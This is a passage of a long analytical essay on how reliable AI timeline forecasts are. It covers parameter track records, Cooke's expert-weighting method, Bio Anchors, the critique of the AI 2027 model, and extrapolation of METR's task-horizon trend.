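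5. Check that the method and the forecasters are comparable. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI or to long-range questions. Substitutes for a record need the same scrutiny. For years after 2030, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often discuss forecasts with each other.

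6. Vary the parameter and see how far the output moves. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa did this for a model with eight parameters. Two had large effects: how fast improvements to AI software get harder to find, and how much more capable AI must become to automate a further share of the work. The others made little difference, so better estimates of them would hardly change the date.

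A reader short of time could do the last step first, then look for a record only for the parameters that matter.

### Four parameters

Observers can estimate *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, from the number of chips and how long they ran. It grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more calculation. Forecasts of calculation per dollar have a record, since researchers such as Farmer and Lafond have tested extrapolations of hardware costs against later data. Spending depends on what investors and executives decide, and forecasts of it have only a partial record. Forecasters have tended to expect too little growth in AI, as they did with AI companies' revenue in 2025. Kwa assumes that computing power will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. His figures for the 2030s have much less support than his figure for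 next year.

The doubling time of the task horizon also has a partial record. Published forecasts of task horizons clearly beat an assumption of no change, but they could not beat the trend they extended, and they looked ahead about a year at most. The parameter has a large effect on the model's forecast. With a constant doubling time instead of a shrinking one, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project model reached full automation of coding in 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, it did so in 2030.

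The third parameter is the task horizon sufficient for an *automated coder*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues define as an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. No one can observe this horizon before such an AI exists, and perhaps not even then. To measure it, METR would need to know how long people take to complete tasks that last months or years, and Kokotajlo feared in 2025 that the cost would make METR give up measuring task horizons by 2027.

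When Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the threshold from three years to one, he removed about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3). At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months. But the size of one revision is a poor measure of uncertainty. Lifland's 80% interval in 2025 covers almost 14 doublings, or about four and a half years. Kokotajlo argues for a low threshold partly because an AI may only need to handle tasks that are long enough for its abilities to keep growing faster than the tasks it has to do. Lifland wrote in a comment for the AI Futures Project that he did not feel he fully understood this argument.

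The last parameter is how much faster research goes once AI does most of it. Even the current speedup is in dispute. METR measures how much AI speeds up programmers by having them do about half of their tasks without it. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to work this way, even for $50 an hour, and that 30% to 50% were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore misses the people and tasks that AI helps most, so its estimate is probably too low.

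Epoch AI tried another method with the opposite bias. It used AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to do the work of 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex software. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built different things.

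Getting from faster coding to faster research requires a further assumption. A July note from METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula:

research speed-up = *M*^*β*

Here *M* is the factor by which AI multiplies code output, and *β* is the share of researchers' time spent on coding. If they spend half their time on it and produce eight times as much code, research goes about 2.8 (√8) times as fast. The formula assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of other work by using more code. If they can't, the other half of the work takes as long as before, and the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. The gap widens as *M* grows. When *M* is 100, the first formula gives a speed-up of 10 and the second gives just under 2.

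Research also needs computing power for experiments. In Kwa's model, when AI can do 99% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 1% and put 100 times as much labour into each task. If computing power stays fixed, his parameter ranges imply that this multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5. Lifland's central estimate in 2025, for a somewhat different milestone, was 8.5. No research programme has ever worked this way, so no scored forecasts can help a reader choose between these numbers.

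| Parameter | Record up to a year ahead | Record five or more years ahead | Example of its effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute | Yes for hardware prices, partial for spending | Partial, for hardware prices only | About 1 year, from lower growth in compute and staff |
| Doubling time of the task horizon | Partial | None | 4 years, between Kokotajlo's two constant trends |
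| Task horizon sufficient for an automated coder | None | None | 6 months for Kokotajlo's revision, 4.5 years across Lifland's interval |
| Speed-up of research once AI does most of it | None | None | About 2 years, from assuming less speed-up before full automation |

The effects in the last column come from different versions of the models, so they are only roughly comparable. But they are large enough that a forecaster who fixed the parameters without a record at single best guesses would get far too narrow a range of dates.

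### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

When a parameter has no record, forecasters usually ask experts, but they can still test those experts on related questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method, which he called the *classical model*. Analysts have used it to estimate risks from nuclear power, volcanoes and melting ice sheets.

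Each expert answers the real questions and a set of *seed questions* from the same field, often about ten. The researchers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For every question, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

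Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by luck, miss these shares by at least as much as this expert did:

calibration = P(χ²₃ > 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*))

*N* is the number of seed questions, *p* is the share of answers that should fall in a section, *s* is the share that did, and χ²₃ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. Anna's four sections contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. Ben's contain 0, 2, 4 and 4, so the truth was above his 95% limit four times. The sum is 0.044 for Anna, which gives her a calibration score of 0.83, and 0.622 for Ben, which gives him a score of 0.006.

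Calibration alone would reward people who give enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the answers are:

information = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

Here *r* is the share of the plausible range that a section covers. If the plausible range is 0 to 100 and an expert answers 5, 50 and 95, her information score is zero, because she has only said that all values are equally likely. Suppose Anna typically answers 20, 50 and 80, while Ben answers 40, 50 and 60. Their information scores are 0.23 and 1.15.

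An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, which is 0.19 for Anna and 0.007 for Ben, so Anna gets about 96% of the weight and Ben about 4%. The method also sets a minimum calibration score, and Ben would get no weight if that minimum were 0.05. His ranges are three times narrower than Anna's, but calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so informativeness matters mainly when experts are about equally well calibrated.

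A fair test of the method must use questions that did not help set the weights. Colson and Cooke ran one in 2017 on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested the combined forecast on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on the product of calibration and information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat worse calibrated on the new questions than the equally weighted ones. An earlier test by Robert Clemen on 14 studies found no clear advantage for performance weights.

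Both tests used answers to some seed questions to predict performance on others in the same study. They didn't test whether good answers to seed questions predict good answers to the real ones, most of which nobody can check. The choice of seed questions is therefore crucial for AI. Questions about last year's benchmarks are poor seeds because experts may remember the scores, and because a benchmark score is not much like the task horizon that an automated coder needs.

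Better seed questions would resemble the parameter and have answers that nobody has published. For the doubling time, researchers could ask about a model that METR has tested but not yet reported on. For the automated coder, they could ask what task horizon AI had when it took over a smaller job at some company, such as writing routine software tests. For the speed-up of research, a company could halve one team's computing budget for a month and ask experts to predict how much less the team would achieve.

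The seeds for the last two would still involve smaller changes than the ones forecasters care about, and they might change the estimates very little. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk, so weighting the participants by accuracy would have barely changed the average belief.

### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, completed a draft report known as *Bio Anchors*, which estimated when AI might have an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI by comparing it with the human brain and with biological evolution. She then calculated when a company could afford to train one, using three more parameters: how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed, how fast the price of computation falls, and how much companies will spend.

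The largest known error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated from language models that the computation needed had halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months). Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. Even the slow end of the interval gives a factor of about 20. Researchers still disagree about how to measure this progress. Kwa, who calls the existing estimates highly uncertain, assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in early 2026, which would halve the computation needed about every five months.

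Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. Together, these imply that affordable computation grows about 1.9-fold a year from 2025, while Kwa assumes 2.6-fold. The difference compounds to a factor of almost three by 2028. Neither forecast has resolved, and they measure slightly different things.

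The tournament's superforecasters also predicted some of these inputs. Hadshar put their forecasts into Cotra's model and kept her estimate of the computation required. The table gives the resulting probabilities that a company could afford that much computation.

| By | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | about 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | about 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

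Since only these inputs differed, the superforecasters must have expected slower growth than Cotra did in what companies could afford. Cotra's forecast was already much too slow, at least for algorithmic progress. This agrees with the superforecasters' record on benchmarks and is a reason not to replace a specialist's inputs with theirs merely because they have done better in geopolitics.

Errors of this kind can move the final date by a decade. Tom Davidson later built a model that estimated the required computation with Cotra's method and added the effect of AI on research. According to the AI Futures Project, the model originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than expected, and with updated inputs the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Cotra had moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 by 2022.

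Cotra's candidate values for the amount of computation required to train transformative AI spanned more than ten orders of magnitude, depending on which biological comparison she used. Nobody will learn the right value until such an AI exists. Updating the model's other inputs therefore corrects the parts people can check, but it doesn't change the input that contributes most of the uncertainty.

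The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts based on the brain have had a surprisingly good record. It mentions Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Their forecasts look good next to what most people probably expected at the time, but they have not resolved. Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, which was clearly wrong, and he later changed the date to 2040. These three forecasts are not a track record, because they were chosen for being famous and only one has resolved.

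### titotal's criticism of the *AI 2027* model

*Timelines Forecast*, the 2025 model that supported *AI 2027*, gave substantial weight to task horizons that grow faster than exponentially. In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this assumption largely determined the model's result.

In the faster-than-exponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take:

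*d* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

As *n* grows, this approaches *d*/(1 − *r*). With *d* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.9, the task horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its starting value or the threshold. As titotal pointed out, an AI that started with a task horizon of a nanosecond would still reach a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. When one reader reran the whole model, which also included slower curves, with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date was still 2035.

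The 10% figure was thus one of the most important numbers in the model, but the forecasters gave it no range of uncertainty. Varying it also shows how it hides a disagreement about another parameter. Jurkovic's threshold was about ten doublings away and Lifland's about sixteen:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to 10 doublings | Months to 16 doublings | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
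| 0% | 45 | 72 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 50 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds are 27 months apart if the doubling time is constant, but only about 7 months apart if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The curve's shape therefore helped bring their dates close together, and someone who saw only the dates could easily have concluded that the threshold didn't matter much.

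The critique by titotal also tested the model's equation for how much AI speeds up research by running it backwards. The equation implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools was 3% to 30%. The write-up presented fitting a curve to scores on the benchmark RE-Bench as a step in the second method, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use the curve. The forecasters had entered their own estimates of when AI would reach the top score, and Jurkovic's were much earlier than the curve's.

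titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, given a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. Depending on the curve, the task horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold between mid-2026 and 2031 or never, and Lifland's between mid-2026 and 2035 or never. One of the six, a gently accelerating curve, fitted the past as well as a version of the forecasters' curve with three adjustable numbers. By 2030, the gentle curve predicted a task horizon of a few months, while the forecasters' curve predicted an infinite one. Eleven data points were too few to distinguish between the two. Mid-2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder, which is evidence against the fastest curves, but the remaining curves still give widely different dates.

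### The forecasters' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The backwards test had exposed an error in how the program filled in the speed-up between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. The speed-up rose from a factor of 1.1 to 8.5, and at the halfway point the program used the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Correcting this moved the median about nine months later. All the changes, which included fixes for problems another critic had found and a few improvements of their own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

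They disagreed that the nanosecond example discredits the curve, arguing that how long a doubling takes depends on how capable AI already is. An AI with a much shorter task horizon would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings are slower, so anyone who lowers the starting value should also lengthen the first doubling time. This answers the example well, but the 10% figure is still just as important, and they agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

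They also defended faster-than-exponential growth, and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite task horizon by METR's definition, and exponential growth can't reach infinity in a finite time. If such an AI is possible, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. They added that tasks lasting years depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do one-year tasks may need to learn little more to do two-year ones.

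These arguments support an eventual acceleration much better than one that has already begun. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months, but he called this weak evidence. By the six steps, forecasters have no record at any forecast horizon of predicting how fast doublings get shorter, because nobody has scored such forecasts and METR has too few data points to measure the rate.

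Titotal thinks people should not base major decisions on a model without strong theoretical reasons or a good fit to data. The forecasters answered that someone deciding whether to go to law school already relies on some view of when AI will transform the job market, and that a model is better than unaided intuition. Even if that is true, the date a model gives may deserve little confidence.

### What changed in the later models

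In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. With Lifland's central values, the old one had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was faster than exponential, and the new one predicted December 2031. The project broke the five-year difference down as follows:

- about two years from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated
- about one year from including the computing power that experiments need
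- about one year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff
- about one year from other parameters, including 0.6 years because task horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected

The first two items, which account for about three of the five years, came from changes to the equations. The old model had also left out diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement in software to take more work than the last. Checking every parameter of the 2025 model would not have revealed this omission, because diminishing returns were not a parameter. So the six steps can't replace checking the equations, as titotal did by running the model backwards. That check may not be possible for claims that look much further ahead. Kwa thinks he probably can't test his own model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

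The new model still lets doublings get easier, but it treats the rate as uncertain, with a central estimate of 8% instead of 10%. Kwa objects that the task horizon is too poorly defined to determine this rate, so his model instead uses the share of research tasks that AI can do. In the median case, it reaches 99% automation in 2032, even though he assumed no faster-than-exponential growth in task horizons. He concludes that the AI Futures Project's results are fairly robust to simplification. But his result doesn't independently confirm theirs, because he based his parameter ranges on educated guesses, other forecasters' models and conversations with people in the field.

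Lifland also adjusts the model's output by hand. The December model's median for the automated coder was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found. He had made a similar correction to the 2025 model, from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought the corrected date looked more accurate. The later adjustment is one of the few in the field based on experience with the same kind of model, but that experience is a single case, and the automated coder does not exist yet.

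The 2026 updates mostly moved the dates earlier again. Between December and the first quarter's update, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its dates were only slightly earlier, but that better evidence and a better model had made it somewhat more confident in them. The model now also used coding uplift and company revenue. The threshold for uplift is still an estimate of what full automation requires, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that.

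Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and data but still disagree. Lifland guessed in his comment that their difference outside the model is mostly intuitive, with recent progress in coding making Kokotajlo feel that an automated coder will arrive in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. But Kokotajlo did say in December 2025 which observations would change his mind. He would expect the automated coder sooner if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled.

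## How far a trend can be extrapolated

The parameters with the best records, such as the price of computation, are growth rates. Forecasters turn a growth rate into a date by assuming that the growth will continue. Researchers can score this assumption much as they would a person's forecasts. They pick a past year, extend the trend using only the data available then, and compare the result with what happened next.

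### Technology costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested cost forecasts for products ranging from transistors to beer. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes in cost.

Their model treats the logarithm of the cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the effect of a shock never wears off. A forecaster estimates the drift as the average change over the last *m* years and extends it *τ* years ahead. Apart from a correction for short series, the average squared error is then:

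error variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*K* is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over *τ* years. The second comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the drift. That estimate is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats the same error in each of the *τ* years, which multiplies the variance by *τ*².

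With five yearly changes, the bracket equals 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 10 + 100/5 = 30 for a forecast ten years ahead. The ten-year forecast therefore has 25 times the variance and five times the typical error. Using 20 yearly changes would lower its figure from 30 to 15, but no amount of data could bring it below 10. The second term is larger than the first when *τ* is larger than *m*, so when a forecast extends further ahead than its data go back, its error comes mainly from misjudging the rate of change.

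Farmer and Lafond found that actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. They attributed the difference to shocks that tend to come in runs, with one expensive year following another. They allowed for this when they forecast the price of solar panels from 2013, after it had fallen by about 10% a year for decades. Their 95% range runs from 33% cheaper to 22% more expensive one year ahead, and from 91% cheaper to 53% more expensive ten years ahead.

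This record probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used the complete data to decide which technologies were improving. For example, they left out nuclear power, whose costs rose, but a forecaster in its early years could not have known that they would. People make a similar selection in AI when they choose to extrapolate the task horizon because it has risen so steadily.

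Forecasters can also extrapolate costs from cumulative production instead of time, on the theory that each doubling of production cuts the cost by a constant percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that they usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

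Simple models like these have forecast the costs of energy technologies better than experts have. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the true cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer to it. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that experts were often seriously overconfident in earlier reviews of technology forecasts, which fits these results.

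All the methods Meng and colleagues tested underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. In Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts, however, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend. Forecasters therefore can't correct extrapolations by always adjusting them in the same direction. Meng and colleagues also studied only one period and a group of related technologies, as a team member acknowledged in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

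### Why some long projections held

Climate scientists have projected global temperature successfully over several decades. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with temperatures up to 2017. It first compared the warming over time, and then the warming for a given change in *forcings*, the influences that heat or cool the planet, such as greenhouse gases. On the second comparison, which removes errors about how much people would emit, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations.

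A climate model with correct physics can still give the wrong temperature for 2017 if its users misjudged emissions. Similarly, a model of AI progress could correctly relate computing power to ability and still give the wrong year for a given ability because companies bought more or fewer chips than expected.

Projections of world population have also been fairly accurate. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found an error of 4% in a world projection made 40 years earlier. Eleven projections made since 1957 missed the world population in 2000 by 2.6% on average. Errors were larger for individual countries and age groups, but some of them cancelled out in the world total. Our World in Data reaches a similar conclusion about the United Nations' projections and advises caution about those for 50 to 100 years ahead.

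Population changes slowly because most of the people who will be alive in ten years are alive already. Demographers can count them and know roughly how many women will be of childbearing age. Birth rates are harder to predict, but a mistake about them takes decades to have a large effect on the total. Temperature also responds slowly, because carbon dioxide builds up in the air over many years. Scientists can also test the physics of greenhouse gases separately from the projections. Climate scientists writing for RealClimate (2019) concluded that climate models had succeeded "for mostly the right reasons".

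Extrapolating technology costs has less support of either kind. Farmer and Lafond showed that cost trends tend to persist, but had no theory of why some technologies improve much faster than others. They also found that the fastest-improving technologies had the largest shocks.

Solar panels took 57 years to become about 2,330 times cheaper, while a task horizon that doubles every four months grows by the same factor in less than four years. Extrapolating the task horizon therefore covers much more change than extrapolating solar prices over the same number of years. Nobody has a tested theory of how long a task an AI will manage after a given amount of training, so extrapolating the task horizon is more like extrapolating technology costs than projecting population or temperature.

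The units are also a problem. Farmer and Lafond had trouble even with costs, because a television from one decade is a different product from a television in the next. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale whose units are all the same size. Without such a scale, nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. The task horizon is measured in hours of human work, but Fithian found that multiplying it by the same factor isn't always equally hard.

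### From 16 hours to a working year

The three-parameter formula shows how much the doubling time matters. Suppose the task horizon is 16 hours today and an AI needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, to do a certain job. That threshold is a judgement that no track record supports, but the same arithmetic applies to any threshold. The task horizon has to grow by a factor of 125, which takes about 7 doublings (log₂ 125 ≈ 7).

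METR fitted three doubling times to the results in its Time Horizon 1.1 release, METR (2026). They differ only in which models METR included.

| Models included | Doubling time | Wait for one working year | Extra wait for three working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years | 141 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years | 208 days |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 years | 311 days |

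In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Extrapolating from then, the time horizon would reach one working year in January 2028, November 2028 or early 2030, depending on the doubling time used. Tripling the threshold to three working years delays each date by less than a year, whereas using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest delays the date by about two years.

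The starting value is uncertain too, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much uncertainty comes from the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. If those times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as skilled people's times typically differ, every task horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or 107 to 235 days in the example.

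Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all task horizons are wrong by the same factor, the line on the chart moves up or down but its slope stays the same. The slope would change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had without more data from METR.

### What earlier fits predicted

METR's first fit, published in March 2025, covered models released since 2019 and gave a doubling time of 207 days. The leading model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a task horizon of about one hour. According to its log, METR added Claude Mythos Preview about 400 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows what each doubling time implies for that period.

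| Doubling time | Task horizon after 400 days, starting from one hour |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.8 hours |
| 131 days | 8.3 hours |
| 89 days | 22.5 hours |
| METR's measurement | 16 hours or more |

Only the first row tests a forecast, because METR calculated the other two doubling times partly from models released during those 400 days. The 207-day trend predicted a task horizon at least four times too short and would have reached 16 hours about 14 months late, though it was still closer than a forecast of no change. It was fitted to six years of data, which should have made it more reliable if growth were steady, but it did poorly over little more than a year.

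METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so some of the apparent speed-up since the first fit could come from the new tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours.

A forecaster who gave more weight to recent models would have done better. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the whole period in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). He had earlier seen good arguments for a much larger jump in 2025, perhaps to a task horizon of eight hours by August. That jump didn't happen, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

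The faster-than-exponential curve published with *AI 2027* also looked wrong that month, but it turned out to be only a few months early. It showed a task horizon of four hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, which a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called strong evidence against the curve. METR's chart, as Naam reproduces it, shows about four hours at 80% success for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Doubling every 207 days from GPT-5's 25 minutes would have given about an hour by then. One disappointing model is therefore weak evidence about a trend, though the curve's success so far doesn't support its later part, where the task horizon becomes infinite.

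Other measurements in 2026 also showed fast growth. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in May that new models were ahead of its earlier trend for cybersecurity tasks. It estimated that METR's 80% task horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, or about 128 days. Nobody has a reliable direct measurement of the rise in the task horizon since then. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd of the organisation 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours, but this relies on an assumed conversion from index points to hours.

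Growth on real work looks different, and depends on how reliable the AI has to be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the estimated success of its agents on research tasks inside the company:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% task horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The same curves give an 80% task horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of about a year and a half. The 80% figures are rough because they lie far outside the task lengths in the table, but Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after his own adjustments.

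On METR's benchmark, the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar. But in OpenAI's work, the agents apparently became much better at sometimes completing a long task and only slightly better at reliably completing short ones. The 50% trend may therefore not predict when AI will be able to do a job that allows few failures.

### Reasons to expect a continued trend or a break

The main argument for a continued trend is that nobody has shown that growth in METR's measure is slowing. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It decided against fitting an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a maximum. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the maximum. This is a good reason not to estimate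 a maximum from the data, but there may still be one.

Farmer and Lafond's results also give some support for expecting trends to continue. Several of their technologies suddenly changed pace, but the forecasts still did reasonably well across the whole set. However, their record doesn't cover growth as fast as an 89-day doubling time, which multiplies the task horizon by about 17 a year. The fastest of their technologies, DNA sequencing, became cheaper by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

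One argument for a slowdown is that companies cannot keep multiplying the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share becomes sizeable.

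Reinforcement learning is also harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as in choosing a new direction for research. According to Newsroom America, METR's updated results in November showed that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The slowdown is predicted to appear by the end of 2027.

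Money will eventually limit growth too. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year. The largest run would cost $27 billion after three years and $59 trillion after ten, about half of what the world economy produces in a year. Spending could triple every year for three years, but not for ten unless AI makes the economy vastly larger. Electricity sets a similar limit, since more computing requires more power unless chips become efficient fast enough. Cheaper chips and better algorithms could keep AI improving after spending slows, but probably not at the same rate.

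Farmer and Lafond noticed that quantities produced are more likely than costs to depart from an exponential trend. They calculated that solar energy would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued, and it is not on course to do so. Forecasts of computing power could go wrong in the same way, because they depend on how many chips companies make and buy as well as on the chips' price.

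The argument for faster growth is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They found that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

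If the task horizon's growth sped up by the same factor, its doubling time would fall from 89 days to 47. The seven doublings from 16 hours to one working year would then take about 11 months. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote that some of the evidence would naively imply extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That is below most of METR's range.

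The rate may not have doubled permanently. METR itself warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increases in spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

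dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index and found that the points also fit a one-off jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Outsiders can't determine whether this happened, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The company said this evidence could help competitors speed up their own research.

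METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it said it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Companies or governments could also decide to slow development, as *Quickly, There's No Time* notes, and no trend in past results can predict that decision.

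Some of these arguments can be tested by the end of 2027, while others can't:

| Possible change | Evidence to look for | Testable within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning brings smaller gains | Doubling times of new models on METR's longer tasks | Yes, if the new tasks give reliable measurements |
| AI speeds up research further | Growth in companies' capability indices, including unreleased models | Yes, if companies publish the data |
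| Benchmarks pull further ahead of real work | Success at fixed task lengths inside AI companies | Yes, for companies that keep reporting it |
| Money or power runs short | Spending plans and data centres under construction | Only for the next few years of growth |
| Companies or governments slow development | Pauses, delayed releases and new laws | Only for decisions made in that year |

The best test would be to write down forecasts now. A doubling time of 89 days implies about four doublings in a year, while one of 196 days implies fewer than two. Growth in Anthropic's index should return towards the old rate if the company's faster progress came from a single jump, and rise above the new rate if AI is speeding up research more and more.

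### One, three and ten years ahead

The differences between METR's three doubling times compound quickly. Starting from 16 hours, they give these task horizons, with a working year again taken as 2,000 hours:

| Doubling time | After one year | After three years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 58 hours | 770 hours | 3,200 working years |
| 131 days | 110 hours | 2.6 working years | 2 million working years |
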